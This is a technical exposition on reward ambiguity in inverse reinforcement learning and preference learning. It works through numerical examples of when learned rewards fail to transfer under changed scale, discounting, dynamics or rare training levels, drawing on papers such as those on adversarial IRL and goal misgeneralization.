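Agents often have to maximise a learned reward together with something else. Amin and colleagues describe a person whose goal in every task is the sum of two parts. The agent has to learn the part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy towards other drivers. It then adds the part it knows, which is specific to the task, such as a reward for parking successfully.

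The scale of the learned reward now matters. An expert who bakes when the cake is worth 10 and the toast 6 would also bake if they were worth 100 and 60. Suppose baking also uses electricity, which subtracts 2 from the robot's reward. Under the true reward, baking is worth 7.29 − 2 = 5.29, so the robot should make toast. Under the larger reward, baking is worth 72.9 − 2 = 70.9, compared with 60 for toast, so the robot bakes and has a regret of 0.71. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number did not change the best behaviour when the learned reward was the agent's only goal. Amin and colleagues prove that once arbitrary task rewards are added, two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

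A softmax expert's choices do not always determine the scale of its reward because, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out, a larger reward can produce exactly the same choices as a smaller one if the expert is also noisier. An observer who knows the noise level can also determine the scale. Adding a known objective in the same environment is then harmless, because it changes the differences in value between policies by the same amount under the true and learned rewards.

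With language models, the second objective is usually a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the earlier version gives two responses equally often, and the learned reward scores one of them higher by 1. With a penalty of weight 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2, that rises to 88 per cent. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so a developer can make up for an unknown scale by tuning the weight, provided there is some other way to judge the results. Knox and colleagues describe the same issue in training the reward model itself. If that training includes a second term, rescaling the reward may affect that term in undesirable ways.

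An agent can also use a known reward to measure an unknown one. Amin and colleagues describe an agent that chooses the tasks. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the agent sets a known bonus or charge for staying. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus the bonus is at least 0. The agent adjusts the bonus after each demonstration, halving the range of possible values. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate each one to within 0.001, however many states there are, because each demonstration covers all of them. In the kitchen, the observer could raise the price of electricity until the expert switches to toast. The expert switches at 1.29, which is how much better the cake is.

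### Experts who discount differently

The experts so far have all discounted exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that *hyperbolic discounting*, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and slowly later, so a person's preferences can reverse as time passes.

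Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after exercising. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before joining, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. They define three kinds of planner. A *resolute* planner keeps to the original plan, joins and exercises. A *naïve* planner joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and never joins. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, and under it all three are ordinary optimal planners.

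Skalse and Abate study softmax versions of these planners in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. They prove that unlimited observation of a naïve or sophisticated planner determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping. The exact ambiguity for the resolute planner remains open. Their main negative result is that, for all three planners, every true reward has an alternative that would produce exactly the same expert behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds in any task where the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, as long as the expert's weight on the next step differs from the agent's γ. If the two weights agree but the expert's discounting is not exponential, the result still holds for some tasks. The problem remains even if the learner knows the expert's discounting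 and planning method perfectly.

The two-door problem shows how ambiguity can do harm. Suppose the expert discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the next step has a weight of one half. Another reward function adds 2 to the true reward for entering room R and subtracts 4 for finishing there. From the corridor, the expert values these changes at 2 − 4/2 = 0, so its behaviour stays the same. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6. Turning right is then worth 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, so the agent turns left for a reward of 0. This proves that a harmful reward fits the data, but not that a learner would choose it. Skalse and Abate's analysis is purely mathematical and does not estimate how often a learner would.

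An agent could avoid the problem by discounting and planning exactly as the expert does. It would then reproduce the expert's behaviour, which for a naïve planner includes the unused gym membership. A designer who wants the agent to do better has to decide which of the expert's preferences to serve, because before joining the gym the expert wants to exercise, but afterwards does not. The data cannot determine that choice, and regret has no clear meaning until someone makes it.

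### When the argument is exactly true

Together, the following conditions guarantee that ambiguity is harmless in an unchanged environment.

- The data are unlimited, and the learner has the right model of how the person acts or judges.
- When the expert is optimal, the learner treats every action that the expert avoids as strictly worse.
- The agent starts where the expert started and stays within the states that the data cover.
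- When the data are comparisons, they reveal the sizes of differences wherever the agent has to weigh chances or trade one prompt against another. They also include clips of different lengths, unless every attempt at the task takes equally long.
- The optimiser finds an exact optimum. An approximate one is acceptable if the data fix the differences in value between policies and the optimiser's errors depend only on those differences.
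- The agent maximises the learned reward alone, or the data fix the scale of the reward and the differences in value between policies.
- The agent discounts exactly as the expert did.

Someone who thinks ambiguity matters only under a shift can reply that several of these failures are actually shifts. That is true of the clumsier hand, which changes the dynamics, and of the expert who discounts differently, because the discount factor is part of the environment. The added objective is harder to classify. The environment is the same, but Amin and colleagues count a new task reward as a new task, and it is fair to say that something has changed.

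The reply does not work for ties, error-free rankings or optimisers that stop early. In these cases, the kitchen, the starting state, the discount factor and the goal all stay the same, but the robot still makes toast when it should bake. Counting a new optimiser as a change does not help, because when the expert is a person, there may have been no earlier optimiser. However, a developer can address these three failures without predicting the conditions in which the agent will work, by ruling out ties, asking judges for more than a ranking, or optimising more thoroughly.

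## What goes wrong when the environment changes?

A developer can rule out ties or train a better optimiser without knowing where the agent will work. Changes in the environment are harder to guard against because the two operations on rewards that leave a softmax expert's behaviour unchanged depend on it. Potential shaping cancels along a path only for one discount factor, and successor redistribution preserves an action's average reward only for one set of transition probabilities. If either changes, a different set of rewards becomes equivalent.

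### Swapping the doors

Suppose a builder swaps the doors at the end of the corridor, so that turning left now leads to room R and turning right leads to room L. The person still wants the agent to finish in room R, so turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right is worth 0. But the shaped reward with Φ(room R) = 1 gives 0.9 for turning right and nothing for finishing in either room. An agent that optimises it still turns right, ends up in room L and gets 0 under the person's reward, so its regret rises from 0 to 0.9.

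The harm depends on which of the equivalent rewards the agent learned. If φ stands for Φ(room R), the learned reward is 0.9φ for turning right and 1 − φ for finishing in room R. After the swap, turning right is worth 0.9φ and turning left is worth 0.9(1 − φ), so the agent wrongly turns right whenever φ is above one half. With φ = −100, which looked like the strangest reward, the agent correctly turns left. The expert's behaviour in the old corridor is equally consistent with every value of φ.

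The reward that behavioural cloning implicitly learns also fails here, because it scores turning right above turning left wherever the doors lead. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) show that their own method learns exactly this reward unless they restrict it. They call such a reward "entangled" with the training dynamics, because it scores each action by what the expert would have done there. In their version of the swapped doors, the agent keeps returning to the start and choosing again, so its losses grow without limit.

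Potential shaping doesn't cause this failure, because it preserves the best behaviour under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. The formula gives a reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), so a learner that followed it would attach the 0.9 to arriving in room R, not to turning right. After the swap, the agent would collect the 0.9 by turning left. But in the old corridor, turning right and arriving in room R always went together, so the data fit a reward for either one equally well.

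### Changing the odds

Redistributing reward among outcomes can do harm even when each action's possible outcomes stay the same. Suppose a machine produces outcome x, worth 2, or outcome y, worth 0, with equal probability. Its average value is 1, so using it is better than taking z, which is worth 0.5. A learned reward of −8 for x, 10 for y and 0.5 for z gives the machine the same average, so an agent using it would make the same choice. If an engineer then adjusts the machine to produce x nine times in ten, its true average rises to 1.8, but its average under the learned reward falls to −6.2. An agent using the learned reward would choose z, the worse option.

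| | Even odds | 90 per cent x |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, true reward | 1 | 1.8 |
| Machine, learned reward | 1 | −6.2 |
| Taking z, either reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The machine has improved, but the agent stops using it. It takes z and loses 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3.

The learned average could have been any number at all. Call the learned values of the two outcomes u and v. To fit the training data, they must satisfy 0.5u + 0.5v = 1. To give the machine an average of L under the new odds, they must satisfy 0.9u + 0.1v = L. The solution is

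u = (L − 0.2) / 0.8 and v = 2 − u.

Setting L to −6.2 gives the −8 and 10 in the example, and setting it to 100 gives 124.75 and −122.75. If the odds had stayed even, both equations would have had the same left-hand side, so L would have had to be 1.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues extends this calculation to every environment. Suppose we choose a target number for each action in each state. For any true reward, training dynamics and new dynamics, there is a reward that differs from the true one only by successor redistribution in training, but whose average under the new dynamics equals the target for every action whose outcome odds have changed. The proof treats each action separately. The old and new odds each add up to 1, so if they differ, neither can be a multiple of the other. The learned rewards can therefore match the true average under the old odds and the target under the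 new odds. If the outcome odds of every action change, then for any behaviour, some equivalent reward makes that behaviour optimal.

The theorem shows that bad rewards fit the data, but it doesn't show that a learner will choose one. An algorithm that prefers small numbers would explain a machine worth 1 by giving both outcomes a reward of 1, rather than 124.75 and −122.75. But that choice is only a guess, and it fails in the other direction. If x turns up only one time in ten, the machine is really worth 0.2, but the agent still values it at 1, so it keeps using the machine and loses 0.3 compared with taking z.

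The theorem applies to any evidence that successor redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes demonstrations from optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy experts. Noisy comparisons of clips are an exception. A judge comparing a clip that ends in x with one that ends in y will usually choose x, but a reward of −8 for x and 10 for y predicts the opposite.

### Outcomes that were impossible before

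Comparisons don't determine the rewards for outcomes that never happened in training. If a next state has probability zero, its reward contributes nothing to the average, so that reward can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards for impossible steps remain undetermined even if the learner gets the exact score of every clip the environment can produce, which is richer evidence than any comparison.

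Suppose the machine could not catch fire in training but does so one time in a hundred in its new building, and a fire is worth −100. If x and y are still equally likely when there is no fire, the machine's true average falls from 1 to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the agent should take z. A learned reward with the right values for x and y may still give 1,000 for a fire. The machine's average under that reward is 10.99, so the agent keeps using it and loses an average of 0.51 each time compared with taking z. The swapped doors are similar because turning right into room L was impossible in the old corridor.

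A designer could show the judge a staged clip of a fire. That works for the accidents the designer has thought of.

### Starting states, actions and the discount factor

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) find that none of the three standard models of an expert (optimal, softmax and maximum causal entropy) guarantees that a learned reward will have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one if the dynamics or the discount factor changes. More generally, a model gives no such guarantee under any other dynamics if successor redistribution never changes its predictions in training, or under any other discount factor if potential shaping never changes them. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment in which the agent's actions never affect the next state, so the discount factor makes no difference to the best action.

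Transfer to new starting states is much easier, and Skalse and Abate call it trivial. The expert's policy shows the best action in each state, regardless of how the agent got there. If the robot arrives to find batter already in the bowl, the best next step is the same as if it had mixed the batter itself.

This argument needs the expert's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never enters, and recordings may contain less. An optimal expert's recordings also fit the reward for throwing the bowl out of the window after a spill. A robot that starts work in a kitchen where someone has already spilled the batter may therefore throw the bowl out, even if it never slips itself. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent can reach every state from the starting states, and under that assumption a softmax expert's recordings reveal its whole policy. Without it, if every session started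 with a full flour bin and nothing in the kitchen could empty it, the recordings would contain no evidence about a kitchen without flour. Starting some demonstrations from a spilled bowl or an empty bin would fill these gaps.

The same distinction applies to a language model that treats each prompt separately. Changing how often the old prompts appear is harmless if the comparisons determined the best response to each one and the model can give those responses. A prompt unlike any in the comparisons is like an unvisited state, so the comparisons may not determine the best response to it.

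Removing actions can lead the robot to a bad choice if it learned from an optimal expert, but not if it learned from a softmax expert. Suppose the oven breaks, and the robot has to choose between toast worth 6 and raw batter worth 0. An optimal expert who always baked never showed which of these is better. The learned reward could give raw batter 7, which is still less than the 7.29 for cake, and the robot would then serve raw batter and lose 6. A softmax expert's behaviour fixes the order of all policies. Banning an action removes some policies without reordering the rest, so the robot still makes the best remaining choice. The same reasoning applies when a limit on cost rules out some policies. Adding actions can cause errors with either expert. Nobody in the old kitchen cooked a frozen pizza, so the reward for cooking one could be anything.

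### Restricting what the reward can depend on

The main objection to Theorem 4.2 is that it relies on a very permissive kind of reward that can vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, using the machine has a single reward of 1. There are then no separate values for x and y to trade off, so redistribution on its own is impossible.

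This only helps if the person doesn't care about the next state. If they want x and not y, their reward depends on the outcome, and a single number for using the machine only reflects how likely x and y used to be. That is the same as giving both outcomes a reward of 1, which failed when x became rare.

Restricting the reward to states and actions also doesn't solve the problem of the doors. Skalse and Abate observe that shaping and redistribution can still be combined to add γ × (average Φ of the next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each action, for any Φ, where the average uses the transition probabilities from training. In the old corridor, this put the reward of 0.9 on turning right.

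Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the reward further, to depend on the current state alone. A state-only reward cannot reward turning right, because it gives the same amount in the corridor for both turns. To explain why the expert prefers turning right, the learner has to make room R worth 1 more than room L. After the swap, the agent turns left.

Their algorithm, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier scores each step using g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The h terms absorb the shaping, so the designer can discard them after training and take only g to the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the algorithm reaches its optimum and four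 conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- So does g.
- The dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
- Every action has a certain outcome.

The proof starts from two state-only rewards that explain the same behaviour. They can differ only by γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Since neither reward depends on the action, this difference must be the same for every action in a state. If each action has only one possible outcome, Φ must therefore be equal across all the states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The links extend this equality to every state, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

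This argument fails when an action's outcome is random, because then only the *average* Φ over the possible outcomes has to match. Suppose the machine's rewards are attached to the states x, y and z, each of these states leads back to the start, and the agent can also wait at the start. The rewards then depend only on the state, and all the states are linked because the start can lead to x, y, z and itself. But Φ can still be 10 at x, −10 at y and 0 elsewhere, because its average is then 0 whether the agent uses the machine, goes to z or waits. This Φ turns the rewards of 2 and 0 into −8 and 10, the same rewards that made the agent abandon the improved machine. So the two-outcome example can meet every condition except that each action must have a certain outcome. Fu and colleagues state that condition in the theorem about their algorithm but not in their more general theorem on state-only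 rewards, although the proof of the general theorem also depends on it.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, with a middle state and two dead ends. From the middle, the agent stays or moves to either end with a probability of one third each. All three states are linked, but raising Φ at one end and lowering it equally at the other leaves the average unchanged. The paper proposes replacing the linking condition with the requirement that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix.

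Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always satisfy this condition. They model P as a random matrix in which every possible set of probabilities is equally likely, because a learner usually doesn't know P. They show that, under this model, the condition holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of states grows. They attribute transfer failures in practice to the training algorithm, not the method's design, and recommend using one optimiser to learn the reward and a different one when using it.

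However, the rank condition doesn't remove the ambiguity. The machine satisfies it because the agent always comes back to the start, yet −8 and 10 both still fit. The matrix P averages over the expert's actions, but the evidence about the reward comes from the differences between actions. The correct condition is that only a constant Φ has the same average for every action within each state.

Randomly generated environments probably meet this stricter condition too. Fu and colleagues tested their method on ones with 16 states and 4 actions. Matching the averages of four actions takes three equations per state, so there are 48 equations for only 15 unknown differences in Φ. The state-only reward matched the true one and led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. A reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better under the new dynamics than acting at random.

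Real environments can be much less varied. If outcomes x and y always come from the same machine at fixed odds, the expert never faces a choice that separates them. A second machine with different odds would be enough to separate them. Demonstrations under different dynamics can also do this. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives conditions under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments are enough for the recovered reward to transfer to any dynamics.

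Fu and colleagues also tested harder tasks. In a maze where they moved the wall between training and testing, only their method with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The rewards that could depend on the action led the agent along its old path, which the wall now blocked. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward in the new body. A copied policy scored −59.

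Restricting the reward to depend only on the state has a drawback when the environment doesn't change. On a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version of the method scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could also reward actions. People often care about how a task is done as well as the result, and a state-only reward can reflect that preference only if the state records how the task was done.

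### Choosing one reward before the move

Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to adopt a convention that picks one of the equivalent rewards. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. Hao and colleagues use a more general version, called a *normalisation*, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, called the anchor. Without a normalisation, the best policy in the new environment is not well defined.

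In the doors example, suppose the convention assigns a reward of 0 to turning left and to finishing in either room. The expert's behaviour then implies a reward of 0.9 for turning right, which gives the shaped reward that fails after the swap. If the convention instead assigns a reward of 1 to finishing in room R, the same behaviour implies a reward of 0 for turning right, which gives the true reward. A convention that is wrong about the person's preferences causes no problems in the old corridor, and the expert's choices there can't reveal the error.

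The anchor therefore needs support from another source. For medical decisions, Hao and colleagues suggest using records of how patients fared under standard care. They study the errors that arise when a learner estimates the chosen reward from limited data and then uses it elsewhere, and they say explicitly that they don't try to resolve the ambiguity.

Their test uses a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The anchor is giving no treatment. The new environment has different clinical dynamics, a different discount factor and a different penalty for straying from a reference policy. They changed the probabilities of clinical events without making any new events possible, so the test doesn't cover anything like the fire. They also measured regret against the reward identified using the anchor, so the results wouldn't reveal a bad anchor.

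Hao and colleagues compared two ways of using the same data. The simpler method first estimates the reward from the expert's demonstrations and then plans in the new environment as if the estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries into the plan. The joint method solves for the reward and the plan at once, which cancels most of the effect of that error. With 2,500 expert episodes, the joint method reduced the squared error in the estimated value of the new environment's states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A policy depends on how the values of different treatments compare, so an error that shifts them all by the same amount doesn't change the choice of treatment.

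Reward accuracy was no better at predicting regret. A variant of the joint method, which starts from the simpler method's answer and corrects it, had a squared reward error of 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the joint method, but both had a regret of 0.168. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference in reward error to the anchor, which is no treatment. The method calculates every reward relative to it, so a mistake in its estimated value carries over to the reward for every other treatment in that state.

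## How much must conditions change before ambiguity does harm?

A tiny change in conditions can do harm where a much larger one does none, depending on the reward the agent learned. Suppose the builder keeps the doors in place but puts a faulty turntable behind them, which sends the agent to the opposite room with probability q. The person still wants the agent in room R, so turning right remains best as long as q is below one half. Learned rewards with φ = 1 and φ = −100, where φ is the potential of room R, both fit the expert's behaviour in the old corridor perfectly. With φ = 1, the agent turns right whatever q is, so it has no regret even if the turntable misfires 49 per cent of the time. With φ = −100, the learned value of turning right exceeds that of turning left by 0.9 × (1 − 202q), which becomes negative once q passes 1/202, or about half a per cent. The agent then turns left and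 loses 0.89.

A shift does harm only if it is distinguishing, and that depends on which rewards the learner still allows. A turntable that misfires 49 per cent of the time is not a distinguishing shift if the learner allows only values of φ between 0 and 1, but a misfire rate of one per cent is enough to make the shift distinguishing if the learner also allows −100.

### What behaviour in one environment reveals

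Write a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, the list has 400 entries. The behaviour of a maximum causal entropy expert leaves one number per state free, so it fixes 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the rewards that explain the behaviour are those of the form

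R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, λ is the weight of the expert's bonus for randomness, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The function v gives the value of each state. Any choice of v produces a reward that fits, and no other reward does.

A reward function is a point in a space with 400 dimensions, and changing v moves the point without changing the expert's behaviour. These movements span 100 of the dimensions. The 300 dimensions at right angles to them form the *identifiable subspace*, which contains the directions of reward that can be inferred from behaviour in this environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, defines the same subspace through sensitivity, calling a direction identifiable if moving the reward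 along it would change the expert's policy. No number of demonstrations can measure the reward along a direction that leaves the policy unchanged.

In the old corridor, one invisible direction adds 0.9 to turning right and subtracts 1 from finishing in room R. After the builder swaps the doors, the corresponding direction adds the 0.9 to turning left instead, about 56 degrees away from the old one. The turntable that misfires half a per cent of the time tilts the old direction by only a quarter of a degree. But a learned reward with φ = −100 lies 100 times as far along that direction as one with φ = 1, so even a slight tilt moves a large amount of error into the identifiable subspace. The harm therefore depends on both the tilt and how far the learned reward is from the true one.

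### Small changes in the dynamics

Larger problems have many invisible directions, so one angle can't describe how they tilt. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, uses *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between an invisible direction of the old environment and one of the new environment. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen from the same environment, until none are left. The first angle is always zero, because adding the same constant to every reward is invisible in every environment. If the largest angle is small, everything that was invisible before the change is nearly invisible after it.

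For a reward learned from one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

loss ≤ (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max}.

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and ε̂ is how far the expert falls short of the best possible behaviour under the learned reward. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner allows, and η and σ are positive constants that depend on the problem. If the learned reward fits the expert perfectly, ε̂ is zero and only the second term remains. Halving sin θ_max then divides the bound by four, and doubling D multiplies it by four.

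The paper also bounds the angle by the size of the change in the dynamics, measured as the norm of the difference between the two transition matrices. The sine of θ_max is at most this norm multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) × √(states/actions). With 100 states and 4 actions, the multiplier is 45 at a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 495 at 0.99, so the guarantee covers a much narrower range of changes when distant rewards count for more.

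This theorem is consistent with Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues because it takes the range D into account. Theorem 4.2 shows that after even a slight change in the odds, some equivalent reward can make any behaviour optimal, but that reward may need enormous numbers. When the two-outcome machine's odds of producing x moved from 50 to 90 per cent, rewards of −8 and 10 were enough to give a learned average of −6.2. If the odds move only to 50.1 per cent, the same average takes rewards of −3,599 and 3,601. A learner that rules out rewards of that size avoids this failure.

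The loss in this theorem includes the bonus for randomness, and the agent keeps that bonus when it acts, so it responds gradually to the faulty turntable. With φ = −100 and a bonus of weight 1, it turns right 71 per cent of the time when the turntable never fails, 67 per cent when it fails once in a thousand, and 50 per cent when it fails once in two hundred. An agent that optimises the learned reward exactly keeps turning right until the failure rate q reaches 1/202 and then always turns left, so a test at a slightly lower failure rate would have given no warning of the switch.

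### Situations that training rarely includes

Conditions can also change when situations that were rare in training become common, even if the rules stay the same. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call each situation a *level*, as in a video game. In their running example, a level is a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese. A *proxy goal*, such as going to the corner, is a different goal that leads to similar behaviour in most training levels.

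A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C of the true reward. The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently, because the question is whether training in a level gives the agent any reason not to pursue the proxy.

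Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which seeks a high average score over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training may stop at any policy within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best average, and 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, so training can stop at this policy. If every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.9, the same mouse can lose more than 0.9 on average. In general, if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no greater than the tolerance, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than C times the share of distinguishing levels there. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy but doesn't show that it will.

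A stricter tolerance would have helped. A policy that loses 0.9 on 1 per cent of levels has an average loss of 0.009, so a training process that accepted only policies within 0.005 of the best would have rejected it.

The trainer in this setting scores behaviour with the true reward, so the ambiguity is about which goal the trained policy pursues, not what the reward is. An observer who infers a reward from demonstrations faces much the same difficulty. Suppose 1 per cent of demonstrations show a mouse leaving the corner to get the cheese. If the observer treats odd behaviour in up to 2 per cent of demonstrations as noise, the corner remains a candidate goal.

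The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. In *minimax regret* training, a second algorithm picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent learns to minimize that worst-case regret. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels, including a deployment made up entirely of distinguishing ones. A mouse that ignored the cheese would exceed this bound, because the second algorithm would pick levels where the cheese has been moved.

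The guarantee holds only if the trainer can create the deployment levels during training and the reward is right in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and note that a reward may be wrong in unusual levels like these. If the trainer had learned a reward for reaching the corner, a mouse in the corner would have no regret under that reward, and searching for high-regret levels would not expose the mistake. Minimax regret training therefore makes the agent reliably pursue a known reward, but someone still has to decide which reward is right.

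Their experiments used three kinds of maze on a 15-by-15 grid. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training levels, and each test used 256 distinguishing levels.

- When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of distinguishing levels before the mouse reliably pursued the cheese.
- When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.
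- In the third maze the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse with the wrong goal wasted time on spare keys. Ordinary training again needed about 10 per cent.

Regret-based training usually worked with fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version edited existing levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible score for each level exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every share above zero that was tested. In practice a trainer usually has to estimate the best possible score, and this can go badly wrong. With estimated scores, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent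 rarely scored highly on distinguishing levels, so the estimates were too low.

The best-known case of this failure came earlier, from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and the agents ran to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that making 2 per cent of the training levels distinguishing ones was enough to prevent this. The share needed varies by environment. Two of the three mazes needed about 10 per cent, and CoinRun may need less than 2 per cent, since Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share.

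### Learning from more than one environment

A second environment may reveal parts of the reward that the first leaves undetermined, and Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. Suppose two maximum causal entropy experts have the same reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. The formula for the reward applies to both experts, each with its own policy and its own unknown values, v₁ and v₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each action in each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that makes 400 equations for 200 unknowns.

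At best, the equations from the two experts determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward. An expert's choice in one environment depends on both an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads. The observer can separate these if the same action leads somewhere else for the second expert, or if the second expert cares more or less about the future.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a checkable condition. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations' coefficients has a rank (its number of independent equations) one less than twice the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held on a 100-cell grid where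 the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell 20 per cent of the time in one version and 40 per cent in the other. On that grid, two experts who differed only in their discount factor were also enough.

The two-outcome machine shows how the second environment helps. Suppose an observer knows that z is worth 0.5 and that the person cares only about outcomes. Watching an expert at even odds reveals that the machine is worth 1 on average, and watching one after the engineer's adjustment reveals an average of 1.8. So

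0.5u + 0.5v = 1 and 0.9u + 0.1v = 1.8,

where u and v are now the rewards for outcomes x and y. The only solution is u = 2 and v = 0. The rewards of −8 and 10 fit the first equation but give −6.2 in the second, so they drop out.

If the person might also enjoy using the machine, the two experts determine only the gap between the values of x and y, which is 2. A bonus for using the machine would fit equally well if both outcomes were worth correspondingly less. The rank condition also fails. With the starting point and the three outcomes as four states, it requires seven independent equations, but the problem has only five, from two choices at the start and one way on from each outcome. An environment in which x could also arrive without the machine would resolve the ambiguity.

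Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe the person in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather or market prices. Suppose the person prefers sunny afternoons. No action in any kitchen affects the weather, so no choice reveals this preference. The ambiguity does no harm while nobody can affect the weather, but it would matter if a new action let the robot do so.

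If the remaining ambiguity is harmless, a designer may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with experts observed in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. This gives a precise test of whether a shift is distinguishing. The test uses only the dynamics and discount factors, so a designer can run it before deployment. If it fails, at least one compatible reward leads to worse behaviour.

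They tried the test on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The agent cannot affect the wind, so no number of experts identifies the reward. But after four experts under different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the learned reward led to optimal behaviour under new patterns. They conjecture that four were enough because there are four wind directions. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, they observed experts under random shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the test showed that the reward would still transfer to shocks of size 0.6, fifteen times the larger size observed.

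### When two environments are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Suppose the observer estimates each machine's average to within 0.01. If the second machine produces x 90 per cent of the time, the gap between the rewards for x and y is between 1.95 and 2.05. If it produces x 51 per cent of the time, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 4, and at 50.1 per cent, anywhere from −18 to 22. In all three cases the two machines have different odds, so perfect knowledge of the averages would give the exact gap.

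Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour build an example that meets the rank condition, but where a reward that fits the training data still fails badly. It has two states and two actions, and the expert earns 1 for each step in the second state. In one training environment the expert's actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other, one action has a very small effect. A reward of −1 for each step in the second state, the opposite of what the expert wants, explains the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, this reward causes a loss of about 4.8, on a scale where earning 1 at every step would total 10.

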